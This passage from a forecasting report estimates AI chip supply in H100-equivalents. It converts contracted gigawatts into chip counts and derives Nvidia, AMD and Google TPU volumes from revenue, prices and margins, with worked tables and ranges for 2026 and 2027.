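The measured ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.5 times the ratio of peak speeds. To correct each chip's H100e by its test results, a forecaster would need to know what every fleet is running, because the correction for the MI355X would be upward on one model and downward on another. The forecaster would also have to redo the work whenever the software improved. It is simpler to keep the H100e based on peak speeds and test how much an error would matter. In the eight-million-package example, using the MI300X's measured training ratio instead of its H100e would cut AMD's share by more than half but reduce the total by only about 2%. The same relative error for Nvidia would change the total by more than a third.

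Vendors' comparisons can be much further from the paper ratio. At GTC 2026, Nvidia showed its GB300 rack producing 50 times as many tokens per watt as the Hopper generation. By Epoch AI's power estimates, the GB300 provides only about 1.7 times as many H100e per watt as the H100. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) points out that Nvidia ran the newer chip in 4-bit, with a technique that predicts several tokens at once, and the older one in 8-bit. AMD also says its MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 when both run in the same mode. AMD competes with Nvidia, but its objection to the comparison is sound.

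### Chips that sell low latency

H100e works worst for inference chips that keep the model in SRAM, such as Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU. Nvidia lists 9.6 petaflops of 8-bit speed for a tray of eight, so each chip is 0.61 H100e, slightly less than a Trainium2. But each chip's SRAM delivers 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Each chip has only half a gigabyte of SRAM, so a rack of 256 has 128 gigabytes in total, less than the memory of two H100s.

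In H100e, the Groq rack counts as 155 H100s and a Rubin rack as 637, but customers buy the Groq rack for its speed. StorageReview reports that it produced 3,401 tokens per second with Google's Gemma 4 31B model and a 100,000-token prompt, about four times the speed of the nearest competitor. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) notes that the premium prices AI companies charge for "fast modes" show that some users will pay for lower latency.

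No fixed conversion rate would make different chips comparable, because their relative speed varies with the operation and the scale. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu et al., 2026) tested an earlier Groq chip with about a tenth of the H100's peak speed. It completed some operations up to 300 times faster than the H100, though mainly at small scale. A typical model such as Llama 3.1 70B needs from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the accelerator. The paper calculates that Groq would be among the best choices for generating answers only if communication between the chips took no time.

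The forecast works best with SRAM chips on a separate line, measured in racks or in tokens per second at a stated speed per user. Amazon's Trainium3SR also belongs on that line, except for any ordinary Trainium3 chips it includes.

### From gigawatts to chips

Many large supply contracts specify electrical power instead of a number of chips. The conversion is

chips = contracted power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead × site overhead)

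Server power per chip includes the chip's share of processors, fans and other parts in the same server. IT overhead covers equipment outside the server, such as network switches. Site overhead, usually called power usage effectiveness or PUE, covers cooling and electrical losses. If the contract states IT power, which excludes cooling, the forecaster leaves out site overhead.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists server power for the GB200 as 1,833 watts per GPU, with an IT overhead of 1.14 and a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. The chip alone draws up to 1,200 watts.

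Anthropic's TPU contract is a useful test of converting power into chip count because both figures are public. SemiAnalysis reported demand for at least one million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025. Ben's Bites' *An in-depth look at TPUv7 Ironwood, the latest generation of Google's TPU* reproduces a SemiAnalysis headline that describes the deal as a "1GW+" purchase. A forecaster who knew only the gigawatt figure could estimate the chip count by assuming that a TPU v7 needs as much power as a GB200, which has a similar 8-bit speed.

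| What the gigawatt covers | Power per chip | Chips | H100e at 2.33 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1,200 W | 833,000 | 1.9 million |
| Servers | 1,833 W | 546,000 | 1.3 million |
| All IT equipment | 2,090 W | 478,000 | 1.1 million |
| Whole site, PUE 1.1 | 2,299 W | 435,000 | 1.0 million |
| Whole site, PUE 1.7 | 3,553 W | 281,000 | 0.7 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of three, although both are for the same contract. None of the rows reaches the million chips that Anthropic ordered, which would provide about 2.3 million H100e if all were TPU v7s. The plus sign in "1GW+" may account for much of the gap, and the TPU may also use less power than a GB200.

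Dividing one gigawatt by one million chips gives 1 kilowatt per chip. If that included each chip's share of power for the whole site, the order would provide over 2,300 H100e per megawatt, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Google's existing TPUs. It is more plausible that 1 kilowatt is the power of the chip alone, as in the earlier tables. In that case, the finished sites will need considerably more than a gigawatt.

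The same mistake can cause a large error for Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 needs 871 watts of IT power, so the 1.4 million chips that Amazon had announced by February 2026 need about 1.2 gigawatts. A forecaster who divided 1.2 gigawatts by the chip's own 500 watts would get 2.4 million chips, which is a million too many.

When a company's fleet contains several generations of chips, the forecaster also has to estimate how much of each it has. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this figure refers to IT power, and assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling shortly before. It estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the 1.9 gigawatts covered whole sites, the estimate would fall to just over a million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's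 cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the interpretation as IT power.

Each generation of chips also delivers more computing power per gigawatt. Using Epoch AI's power estimates, a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, 750 if they are Trainium2s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's plan for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs would therefore equal 4.1 million H100e at the H100's efficiency and 7.3 million at the GB200's. Newer chips could raise the total further. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that early samples of Vera Rubin did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 on DeepSeek R1.

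### When to use H100e, power or dollars

H100e is the best common unit for questions about training, such as how many companies could train a model above a legal threshold of computing power. It requires only one published specification per chip and does not change with prices or electricity use. It is less useful for estimating how many users the chips can serve. Dean, for example, measures the world's supply by processing performance but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of an AI system a company could run.

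Measuring chip supply in power is useful to energy planners and lets forecasters check chip estimates against the data centers under construction, but it is a poor way to track growth in computing power. Dean projected that the site power needed per H100e would fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so computing power could more than double with no increase in electricity use. Rated power can also exceed actual use. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs drew 45–60% of their rated power while generating answers, whereas AMD's MI300 drew 75–100%. Planners who need average consumption rather than peak demand have to allow for this difference.

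Dollars are the natural unit for checking whether buyers can afford the projected chips, because cloud companies publish their capital spending. But a chip's cost depends on who buys it. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that a TPU v7 costs Google about $1.03 an hour to own and run, and costs outside buyers more. In the Qwen test at 20 tokens per second, the TPU at an outside buyer's cost produced 50% more tokens per dollar than a B200, and at Google's cost it produced 77% more.

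Epoch AI has so far valued TPUs at the price Google pays Broadcom, and it plans to adjust that value as Google sells TPUs to companies such as Anthropic. The dollar value of TPU supply will then rise even if Google receives the same number of chips.

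## Estimating Nvidia and AMD volumes from revenue

Nvidia and AMD sell their accelerators to other companies, so their published accounts include the revenue from every chip. The formula from the production calendar turns that revenue into packages, once the forecaster has removed what other products brought in:

packages of model m = (data center revenue − networking − software and cloud services) × model m's share ÷ model m's average selling price

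Nvidia has published most of what goes inside the brackets. Its executives' remarks indicate the approximate shares, and the prices come from outside estimates. AMD discloses much less, so a forecaster has to estimate even how much of its data center revenue comes from accelerators.

### One Nvidia quarter, step by step

The last quarter in Epoch AI's model is August to October 2025. Nvidia reported $43.0 billion of compute revenue and $8.2 billion of networking revenue for that quarter, according to its financial commentary as quoted by Boardroom Alpha.

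Networking revenue comes from switches, cables and other parts that connect chips, so the forecaster leaves it out. The $43.0 billion still includes software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at 1–5%. Removing 3% leaves $41.7 billion of hardware.

The forecaster then splits the hardware revenue by model. VectorShift's summary of the earnings call puts Hopper sales at about $2 billion and H20 sales at about $50 million, which is small enough to ignore. The remaining $39.7 billion was Blackwell, and about two thirds of that was Blackwell Ultra. The prices below are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

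| Chip | Revenue | Price per package | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,600 | 80,000 |
| Blackwell (B200) | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 355,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | $26.5 billion | $43,200 | 615,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million |

Failing to remove networking revenue would have overstated the number of packages by about a fifth. Networking's share of Nvidia's data center revenue has also risen, from 11% in fiscal 2025 (the year to January 2025) to 16% in the following nine months and 20% in the quarter to April 2026, when Nvidia reported $14.8 billion of networking revenue and $60.4 billion of compute revenue. Using the fiscal 2025 share for 2026 would overstate compute revenue by about 11%.

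Nvidia then began reporting data center revenue by type of customer. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress introduced two categories. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" covers smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. These categories don't show how much of the revenue came from networking. In August 2026, Nvidia said networking had grown 18% from the previous quarter. Data center revenue grew at the same rate, so networking's share of it was still about 20%. For later quarters, a forecaster can only assume that the share hasn't changed.

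Sales of central processors (CPUs) also increasingly complicate the estimate. Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue in fiscal 2027 and more than twice that in fiscal 2028. Some of these CPUs ship inside GPU racks and some on their own. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are based partly on the prices of whole racks, so they already include the CPUs inside. A forecaster using those prices therefore needs to subtract only the revenue from stand-alone CPUs.

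### How forecasters infer prices

The most direct evidence of an Nvidia price comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had earned $100 billion from four million Hopper GPUs outside China, or $25,000 each. Both figures look rounded. Epoch AI's own estimates of Hopper revenue add up to about $126 billion, which would imply around $30,000 each. Its midpoint price estimates fall from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025.

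For Blackwell, Epoch AI worked from two directions. One starts with the cost of making the chip:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a cost of $6,400 and a margin of 75–80%, a B200 would sell for $26,000–32,000. Epoch AI trusts this estimate less than reported prices because Nvidia discloses its margin only for the company as a whole.

The other starts with the price of a 72-GPU rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue, and part may go to other component suppliers. After allowing for both, Epoch AI estimated compute revenue at $33,000–42,000 per GPU. Huang had said in 2024 that a stand-alone B200 would cost $30,000–40,000.

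Blackwell Ultra has about 100 GB more memory than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte, that adds $1,500 to the production cost and, at a 75% margin, about $6,000 to the price. Reported rack prices suggest a similar increase. Epoch AI uses a price range of $38,000–49,000.

Nvidia's revenue from a chip depends on who builds the server around it. If Dell buys eight GPUs and adds the other parts itself, Nvidia's revenue covers only the GPUs, but if Nvidia sells the complete server, its revenue also covers the CPUs, memory and chassis. In one breakdown of an eight-GPU H100 server, the full price, including networking, is 38% higher than the price of the GPUs alone. If Nvidia had sold every H100 that way, a forecaster who divided its revenue by the chip's price could have overcounted the chips by more than a third.

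The actual error was probably much smaller. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, which would put the non-GPU parts below 10% of the total. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for server sales instead of modeling them separately. That approach becomes less precise as Nvidia sells more complete racks with its own processors and networking.

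### Testing the model against Nvidia's count

Huang's disclosure also gave forecasters a rare chance to test the method. All figures below run through October 2025 and exclude China. Nvidia's Blackwell count is its "six million" dies divided by two.

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
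| Total | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The model's total is closer to Nvidia's count than its figure for either generation is, because the errors offset each other. They offset less in computing power, since a Blackwell package counts for more than a Hopper. In H100e, the model's total is about 7% below the one that Nvidia's count implies. The Blackwell result is a better test of the model than the Hopper result, because Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025.

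Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell shortfall. The model's 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, which Nvidia would have rounded to five million, not six.

Lower prices might explain the gap. Multiplying the model's Blackwell packages by their midpoint prices gives about $100 billion of revenue. If Nvidia earned that from three million packages, the average price was about $33,400 instead of the model's $39,400. But even if both types of Blackwell sold at the bottom of Epoch AI's price ranges, the average would be nearly $35,000, so lower prices can explain the whole gap only if those ranges are too high. They could be if Nvidia sold many stand-alone B200s or less powerful B100s, since Epoch AI priced every Blackwell as part of a rack system.

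The model may also have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Its 300,000 extra Hopper packages represent roughly $8.5 billion. Moving it to Blackwell would add about 215,000 packages at the model's average price and close nearly half the gap. Most of the error would have to predate August 2025, because Hopper brought in only $2 billion in the following quarter. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's comments on the split fairly specific, which limits how much revenue could be misassigned.

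A combination of the two is the most plausible explanation. With the extra $8.5 billion, three million Blackwell packages would have sold for an average of about $36,200, 8% below the model's figure and within Epoch AI's ranges. If many of the missing packages were B100s, the error in computing power would be smaller than the error in units.

Epoch AI did not resolve the difference. The result suggests that a forecast using this method can get a large vendor's total nearly right but be off by 15% for one chip generation, even with unusually good disclosure.

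### AMD's combined data center revenue

AMD reports a single data center revenue figure for its Instinct accelerators and EPYC server processors. Epoch AI separates the two using AMD's disclosures that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that MI300 revenue passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of that year. The other 2024 figures are assumptions that fit these disclosures, and the 2025 revenue shares are broader estimates.

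| Quarter | Data center revenue | Estimated Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | Over $1 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
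| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

The share fell in early 2025 because demand for the MI325X was weak and US export controls blocked a chip AMD had designed for China. It recovered when the MI350 series arrived.

Epoch AI takes AMD's prices from press and analyst reports:

| Chip | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| MI300A | $6,000–7,500 |
| MI300X | $10,000–15,000 |
| MI325X | $10,000–20,000 |
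| MI350X | $22,000–25,000 |
| MI355X | $25,000–30,000 |

The MI300A's price comes from the cost of El Capitan, a US supercomputer that contains about 44,500 of them. Those chips would have brought in roughly $0.3 billion, mostly in 2024. If the other $4.7 billion of that year's Instinct revenue came from the MI300X, AMD sold between 310,000 and 470,000 of them. At the midpoint price, the total including MI300As is about 420,000 packages. This total is probably slightly low, since AMD said only that Instinct revenue was over $5 billion.

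The second quarter of 2025 is much harder to estimate. If all of AMD's accelerator revenue had come from the MI325X, the low revenue estimate and high price would give 40,000 packages, while the high revenue estimate and low price would give 130,000. Two moderate uncertainties can therefore produce a threefold range. Such extreme combinations rarely come up in Epoch AI's thousands of simulations, which draw a revenue share, price and product mix at random.

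AMD's move from the MI300X to the MI350 series shows why revenue can be a poor guide to units. In the last quarter of 2024, AMD's revenue was $1.8 billion, which implies 144,000 packages at the MI300X's midpoint price of $12,500. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was about $2 billion, which implies only 80,000 packages at $25,000 each, a typical price for the MI350 series. Revenue rose by about a tenth while the number of packages fell by nearly half. Total computing power barely changed, because an MI355X counts for nearly twice as many H100e as an MI300X.

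### Nvidia's 2026 results

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and included the first $20 billion from Vera Rubin. The company did not give a shipment count or an average system price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

The August earnings call provides enough information for a rough price. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said the company's revenue opportunity had grown from about $18 billion per gigawatt with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. She also said that a 4.25-gigawatt site in Portsmouth could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Together, these figures imply

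$40 billion × 4.25 ÷ 1.5 million = $113,000 per GPU

This figure covers everything Nvidia could sell with the GPU, including CPUs, networking and the Groq inference chips, so it is not comparable with Epoch AI's B300 price of $43,200, which excludes networking. If networking is 20% of data center revenue, the comparable Blackwell figure is $43,200 ÷ 0.8 = $54,000. At $25 billion per gigawatt, a gigawatt would contain about 460,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI's estimate of a GB200's IT power is almost the same, so the two price estimates are at least consistent for Blackwell.

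Nvidia probably earns somewhat less than $113,000 per Rubin GPU, because the $40 billion is an opportunity and many customers will not buy every product included in it. If the 4.25 gigawatts covers cooling as well as computers, a typical allowance for cooling lowers the figure to about $94,000. At a middle estimate of $100,000 per GPU, the first $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue represents 200,000 GPU packages, with a plausible range of about 175,000 to 235,000.

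Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027. That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the forecast quarter includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so weekly revenue would rise only about 4%. If Rubin's share of revenue also grows quickly, Nvidia could ship fewer packages per week than it did in the autumn.

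Nvidia's recent quarterly revenue forecasts have been too low. It forecast $91 billion for the quarter to July and took in $96.2 billion, then forecast $108 billion for the next quarter and took in $115.8 billion.

### What the 75% outlook covers

Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from about February 2027 to January 2028, so it nearly matches calendar 2027. In November 2026, the company raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Management cited rising demand and more support from suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*).

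The first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and the forecast for the fourth add up to $424 billion. At 75% growth, fiscal 2028 would reach about $741 billion. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November call, quotes Kress as saying that the new rate also applies to a higher fiscal 2027 base, so the dollar forecast rose by more than the increase of five percentage points in the growth rate would produce alone.

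Nvidia says supply limits its outlook. In August, Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling and that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the end of fiscal 2028. If that is right, the number of packages in 2027 depends mainly on manufacturing capacity, and weaker demand would first reduce the order backlog. The outlook assumes no data center compute revenue from China, so any sales there would be additional.

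Nvidia's supplier commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which is evidence that the company is preparing for this growth. Shilov gives a total of $540 billion, but that includes commitments to customers. At a gross margin of 72–73%, goods sold for $741 billion would cost Nvidia about $204 billion, roughly half of the supplier commitments.

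The $390 billion can't be converted directly into 2027 packages because the commitments extend over several years, although Kress said the largest parts fall within the first three. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Rising memory prices also increase the dollar value of the commitments without adding any chips.

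### Why revenue growth overstates unit growth

If revenue grows at a rate g and average revenue per package rises at a rate p, the number of packages grows at

(1 + g) ÷ (1 + p) − 1

Revenue growth of 75% would mean 75% more packages only if the average price stayed the same. Packages would grow by 40% if the average price rose by 25%, and by 17% if it rose by 50%.

One reason Nvidia's average price is rising is that the company is raising prices for fiscal 2028, partly because memory has become more expensive. Nvidia said the increases would take effect in that year's first quarter, and it expected gross margins to bottom out at 71–72% just before then and settle at 72–73% afterwards. Based on the formula for price and production cost, raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5% takes a price increase of roughly 4% if costs stay the same, and roughly 14% if costs rise by a tenth.

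The change from Blackwell to Rubin matters much more, because each Rubin package brings in $100,000, nearly twice Blackwell's $54,000. If Rubin makes up 45% of data center revenue in the final quarter of fiscal 2027, these prices imply about 6.6 million packages for the year. In a middle case for fiscal 2028, Nvidia's data center revenue would grow by 80%, but the number of packages would grow by less than 25%, to about 8.2 million.

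Applying the 75% growth rate directly to units would give 11.6 million packages in fiscal 2028, over 40% more than the middle case. Computing power would still grow faster than revenue, because each Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell.

### Nvidia's range for 2027

The three cases below assume that Nvidia's revenue outside data centers stays near its latest quarterly figure of $8.2 billion. They also use $57,000 per Blackwell package, which is 5% above the earlier estimate to allow for price increases.

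| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue growth | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Data center revenue | $666 billion | $708 billion | $751 billion |
| Rubin's share of that revenue | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Revenue per Rubin package | $113,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| Rubin packages | 5.0 million | 5.7 million | 6.6 million |
| Blackwell packages | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | 3.3 million |
| Total packages | 6.8 million | 8.2 million | 9.9 million |

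The total is most sensitive to revenue per Rubin package. Lowering it from $113,000 to $85,000 in the middle case, with everything else unchanged, adds 1.7 million packages. Raising revenue growth from 65% to 85% adds about one million, and lowering Rubin's share from 85% to 75% adds about half a million. A reliable rack price for Vera Rubin would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of Nvidia's growth.

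The earlier test suggests that the Blackwell count may be too low. If Blackwell prices are 15% below the estimate, as Nvidia's disclosure might indicate, the middle case rises by about 440,000 packages. Any early Rubin Ultra sales in late 2027 could lower the total, because its larger packages should cost much more and the same revenue would represent fewer of them. If Rubin Ultra earned $35 billion at $200,000 per package, the middle case would fall by about 175,000 packages.

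The cases cover Nvidia's fiscal year. Converting them to calendar 2027 means adding January 2027 and removing January 2028, which would probably lower revenue by a few percent because Nvidia is growing.

One large order provides a rough check. In August 2026, Nvidia said AWS would deploy an additional two million GPUs over eight quarters. If deliveries are evenly spread, AWS would receive one million of them in fiscal 2028, about an eighth of the middle case. That share is plausible for one of Nvidia's biggest customers, but we can't use it to tell which of the three cases is best.

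### AMD's range for 2027

AMD's 2027 volume depends mostly on the MI400 series, which is too new for the earlier prices to apply. Volume can also be estimated from the power capacity in AMD's large contracts. OpenAI plans to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, and Meta's first deployment is one gigawatt. AMD's Helios rack has 72 packages, the same number as Nvidia's Rubin rack. If each package also needs as much power as a GPU at the Portsmouth site, one gigawatt can supply about 350,000 packages.

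The middle case assumes that AMD delivers two gigawatts of MI400 chips in 2027, or 700,000 packages, plus 200,000 older chips. The low case assumes one gigawatt of MI400 chips plus 100,000 older chips, and the high case assumes three gigawatts plus 300,000 older chips. These scenarios are based on contracts, not on AMD's 2026 revenue. A forecaster can test them by adding AMD's later results to the quarterly table.

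If MI400 chips sold for no more than an MI355X, even the middle case would require about $24 billion in AMD accelerator revenue, three times the annual rate in the third quarter of 2025. The MI400 series has 50% more memory and will probably cost more, so the required revenue would be higher. At MI355X prices, the low case would require about $12 billion.

| Vendor | Low | Middle | High | Assumption that moves the total most |
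|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.8 million | 8.2 million | 9.9 million | Revenue per Rubin package |
| AMD | 0.45 million | 0.9 million | 1.35 million | Gigawatts of MI400 chips delivered during 2027 |

AMD's high case is three times its low case, while Nvidia's is only about one and a half times its low case. But Nvidia's low and high cases differ by 3.1 million packages, more than twice AMD's output in the high case.

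## Estimating Google TPU volumes from Broadcom's accounts

Google does not say how many TPUs it makes or what it pays for them. Forecasters can't ignore the gap, because Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly thanks to TPUs. Broadcom, which sells the TPUs to Google, reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, so a forecaster can work from that revenue to a number of chips:

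TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × (1 − networking share) × Google's share of custom chips ÷ average price per TPU

Broadcom publishes its AI revenue, and its executives usually give the networking share on the earnings call. Forecasters have to estimate Google's share and the price per TPU.

Google's share was easy to work out in 2024, when Google and Meta were Broadcom's only large customers for custom chips, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Epoch AI took the 65–70% of Broadcom's $12.2 billion AI revenue that came from XPUs and subtracted the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom, which left $7–7.5 billion for Google. Without a similar figure from Meta for 2025, Epoch AI assumed that Google's TPU spending had grown in line with its capital spending, which rose by about 75%, and got $12–13 billion. A separate estimate that Google made up 90% of XPU revenue gave about $12 billion.

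### From production cost to price

Broadcom doesn't publish TPU prices either, so Epoch AI estimates them from production cost and gross margin, using the same formula as for Nvidia's B200. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs, so at a 60% margin a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Adding 60% to the cost would give only $1,600, and dividing TPU revenue by that price would overcount the chips by 56%.

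The production cost comes from a bill of materials with four main parts. The example below, for a TPU v7, uses Epoch AI's wafer and memory prices, with illustrative values for the number of good dies and packages per wafer and the cost of other parts.

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 × $19,000 per wafer ÷ 42 good dies | $900 |
| HBM | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 |
| CoWoS packaging | $12,000 per wafer ÷ 16 packages | $750 |
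| Packaging failures | 3% of packages, with their dies and memory | $140 |
| Power delivery, circuit board and testing | | $500 |
| Total | | $5,170 |

The total falls within Epoch AI's range of $4,600–5,500. Memory makes up more than half of the total, so the price of HBM affects it much more than the price of a logic wafer does. If HBM cost $20 per gigabyte instead of $15, the chip would cost about $1,000 more to make and, at a 60% margin, sell for about $2,500 more.

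Evidence on the margin comes mostly from remarks by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan. In early 2024 he said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said XPU margins were lower, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45–50% in early 2026, Tan firmly disagreed. Epoch AI uses 50–65%, with 60% as its central estimate.

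On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amie Thuener first gave the chip division's gross margin as 76% and later corrected it to 67%, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The corrected figure fits the 61% operating margin and operating expenses of 6% of revenue that she also gave. Even 67% is probably too high for TPUs, since Broadcom has suggested that XPUs have lower margins than its other chips.

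Broadcom's guidance for the following quarter, total revenue of $34.8 billion at a 73% gross margin, allows a closer estimate. If its software margin stayed at 94%, the chip division would earn about $3.3 billion more gross profit than in the previous quarter on $5.3 billion more revenue. That is a 62% margin on the added sales, nearly all of them AI products. This figure includes networking products, and rounding in the guidance means it could be anywhere from 59% to 65%, but it supports a central estimate near 60%.

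### Why TPU v7 estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000

Epoch AI uses its ranges for cost and margin to estimate that Google pays $9,800–14,700 for a TPU v7, with a median of $12,000. The Information also reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. A semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, although its figures for three older TPUs were close to Epoch AI's.

If a v7 costs $5,000 to make, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 37.5%, well below the range that Tan rejected. To earn 60% at that price, Broadcom would have to make the chip for $3,200, barely more than the cost of its memory in the example above. The $8,000 figure is therefore hard to reconcile with what is known about Broadcom's costs and profits. A price of $13,000 would give a margin of about 62% on a chip that costs $5,000, which is plausible.

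### Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026

Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026, which ran from February to early May. Management expected networking to make up about 40% of that, which left $6.42 billion for XPUs. Epoch AI assumed that 85% of the XPU revenue, or about $5.46 billion, came from TPUs.

The number of chips this buys depends on which TPUs Google was ordering. Epoch AI estimates a mix of about 70% v7 and 30% v6e chips for the first calendar quarter of 2026. The v6e is a smaller model that costs roughly $1,750 to make. The table starts with that mix, a production cost of $5,000 for the v7 and a 60% margin, then changes one assumption at a time.

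| Assumption | Average price | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10,060 | 542,000 |
| Margin of 50% | $8,050 | 678,000 |
| Margin of 65% | $11,500 | 475,000 |
| TPUs are 75% of XPU revenue | $10,060 | 479,000 |
| TPUs are 95% of XPU revenue | $10,060 | 606,000 |
| Half v7, half v6e | $8,440 | 647,000 |
| All v7 | $12,500 | 437,000 |

The margin and the product mix each change the count by about 200,000 chips, while the customer share changes it by about 130,000. The mix is especially hard to check because Epoch AI's estimate of it relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts.

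Epoch AI's own estimate is 441,000 TPUs (310,000 v7s and 131,000 v6es), with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The all-v7 row comes close to that total only by coincidence. Simple division can't reproduce the estimate because the estimate covers January to March, and Broadcom's previous fiscal quarter included January, so Epoch AI's model has to spread the chips from both fiscal quarters over calendar months.

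This shift probably explains only a small part of the gap between 542,000 and 441,000. Broadcom's full-year guidance implies about $8.8 billion of AI revenue in the first fiscal quarter. At that quarter's networking share, TPU revenue would have been about $5 billion. Using that rate for January lowers the starting case by 3%. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from Epoch AI's simulation, which draws costs, margins and product mixes from ranges instead of using one value for each.

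Actual AI revenue for the fiscal quarter was $10.8 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Guidance was off by 1%, far less than the uncertainty in the price or the mix.

### Broadcom's results since then

Broadcom's AI revenue rose to $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, and Broadcom (2026) forecast $21.7 billion for the quarter ending November 1. XPUs made up 73% of AI revenue in the August quarter. The table below assumes the same share for the November quarter.

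| Fiscal quarter | AI revenue | XPU share | XPU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $8.8 billion (implied) | 67% | $5.9 billion |
| February to April 2026 | $10.8 billion | 60% | $6.5 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $16.7 billion | 73% | $12.2 billion |
| August to October 2026 (guidance) | $21.7 billion | 73% | $15.8 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | $58 billion | 70% | $40 billion |

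Forecasters have to update the networking share every quarter. If they had kept the 40% share from the spring, they would have underestimated XPU revenue in the August quarter by 18%.

Tan also said XPU "shipments" had grown more than 3.5 times in a year. If XPUs made up 65% of AI revenue a year earlier, XPU revenue grew by almost exactly that factor, so he probably meant revenue, not the number of chips.

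Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are faster. If TPUs were still 85% of XPU revenue, these figures imply an average price of about $13,000 per chip. That isn't independent evidence of the price if the chip count was calculated from Broadcom's revenue.

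These figures give an estimate of about 2.7 million TPUs for 2026. The first three quarters account for about 1.7 million, and Broadcom's guidance suggests nearly a million more in the fourth.

### TPUs that Google doesn't buy

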